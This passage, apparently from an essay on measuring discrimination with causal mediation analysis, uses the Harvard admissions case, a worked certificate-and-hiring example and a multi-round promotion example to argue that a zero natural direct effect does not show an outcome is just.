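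Kohler-Hausmann's best evidence that this belief plays a separate role comes from the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that, with everything else unchanged, an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a chance of more than 36% if Harvard treated him as White, more than 75% as Hispanic and more than 95% as African American. She replies that someone could accept such figures and still deny that Harvard had wronged him. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action could agree on the direct effect and disagree about whether it was discrimination, but they would need such an estimate to know how large the preference was.

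### When earlier discrimination shapes the mediators

The remaining objection applies even if the direct effect is meaningful and correctly measured. Suppose 100 men and 100 women of equal ability apply for a college training course. The college prefers men and admits 60 of them but only 30 of the women. Everyone admitted earns a certificate. An employer then hires every applicant with a certificate and nobody else.

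| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants of equal ability | 100 | 100 |
| Earn a certificate | 60 | 30 |
| Hired with a certificate | 60 | 30 |
| Hired without a certificate | 0 | 0 |

The employer treats men and women with the same record identically, so

NDE = (1 − 1) × 0.60 + (0 − 0) × 0.40 = 0

NIE = 1 × (0.30 − 0.60) + 0 × (0.70 − 0.40) = −0.30

Thirty women lose a job because a college discriminated against them, even though sex has no direct effect on the employer's decision. A decision that relies on the results of an injustice can pass that injustice on, but the natural direct effect (NDE) leaves out any effect that passes through the mediator M. An NDE of zero therefore does not show that the outcome is just.

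Defenders of the direct effect can accept this conclusion and say that the employer is responsible only for its own decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". There is good reason for that willingness here, because the direct effect of sex is −0.30 when Y is the college's decision instead of the employer's, so the fault lies with the college. Blaming the employer for the whole gap would hide the difference between this employer and one that also rejected women with certificates.

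Kohler-Hausmann questions whether a decision can be separated so clearly from its history. A prejudiced employer learned that prejudice from a society with a long record of excluding certain groups, but nobody excuses the employer for that reason. The employer in the example also chose to require the certificate. If the course teaches skills that the job needs, dropping the requirement would hurt the employer. If it teaches nothing useful, the employer is passing on the college's discrimination for no benefit and would have to justify the requirement under the law on indirect discrimination.

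Separating the steps is least convincing when one organisation controls all of them. Suppose a company has five rounds of promotion, and in each round managers promote 50% of the men and 45% of the equally qualified women. About 31 of every 1,000 men who start reach the top, compared with about 18 of every 1,000 women. A study of the last round that included earlier promotions in M would find a direct effect of only −5 percentage points, although a woman's chance of reaching the top is 41% lower than a man's.

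The name experiment also covers a single step. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave both groups equivalent résumés, so their results exclude any disadvantage Black applicants had already suffered in acquiring education and experience. They also stopped at the callback, before any interview or job offer.
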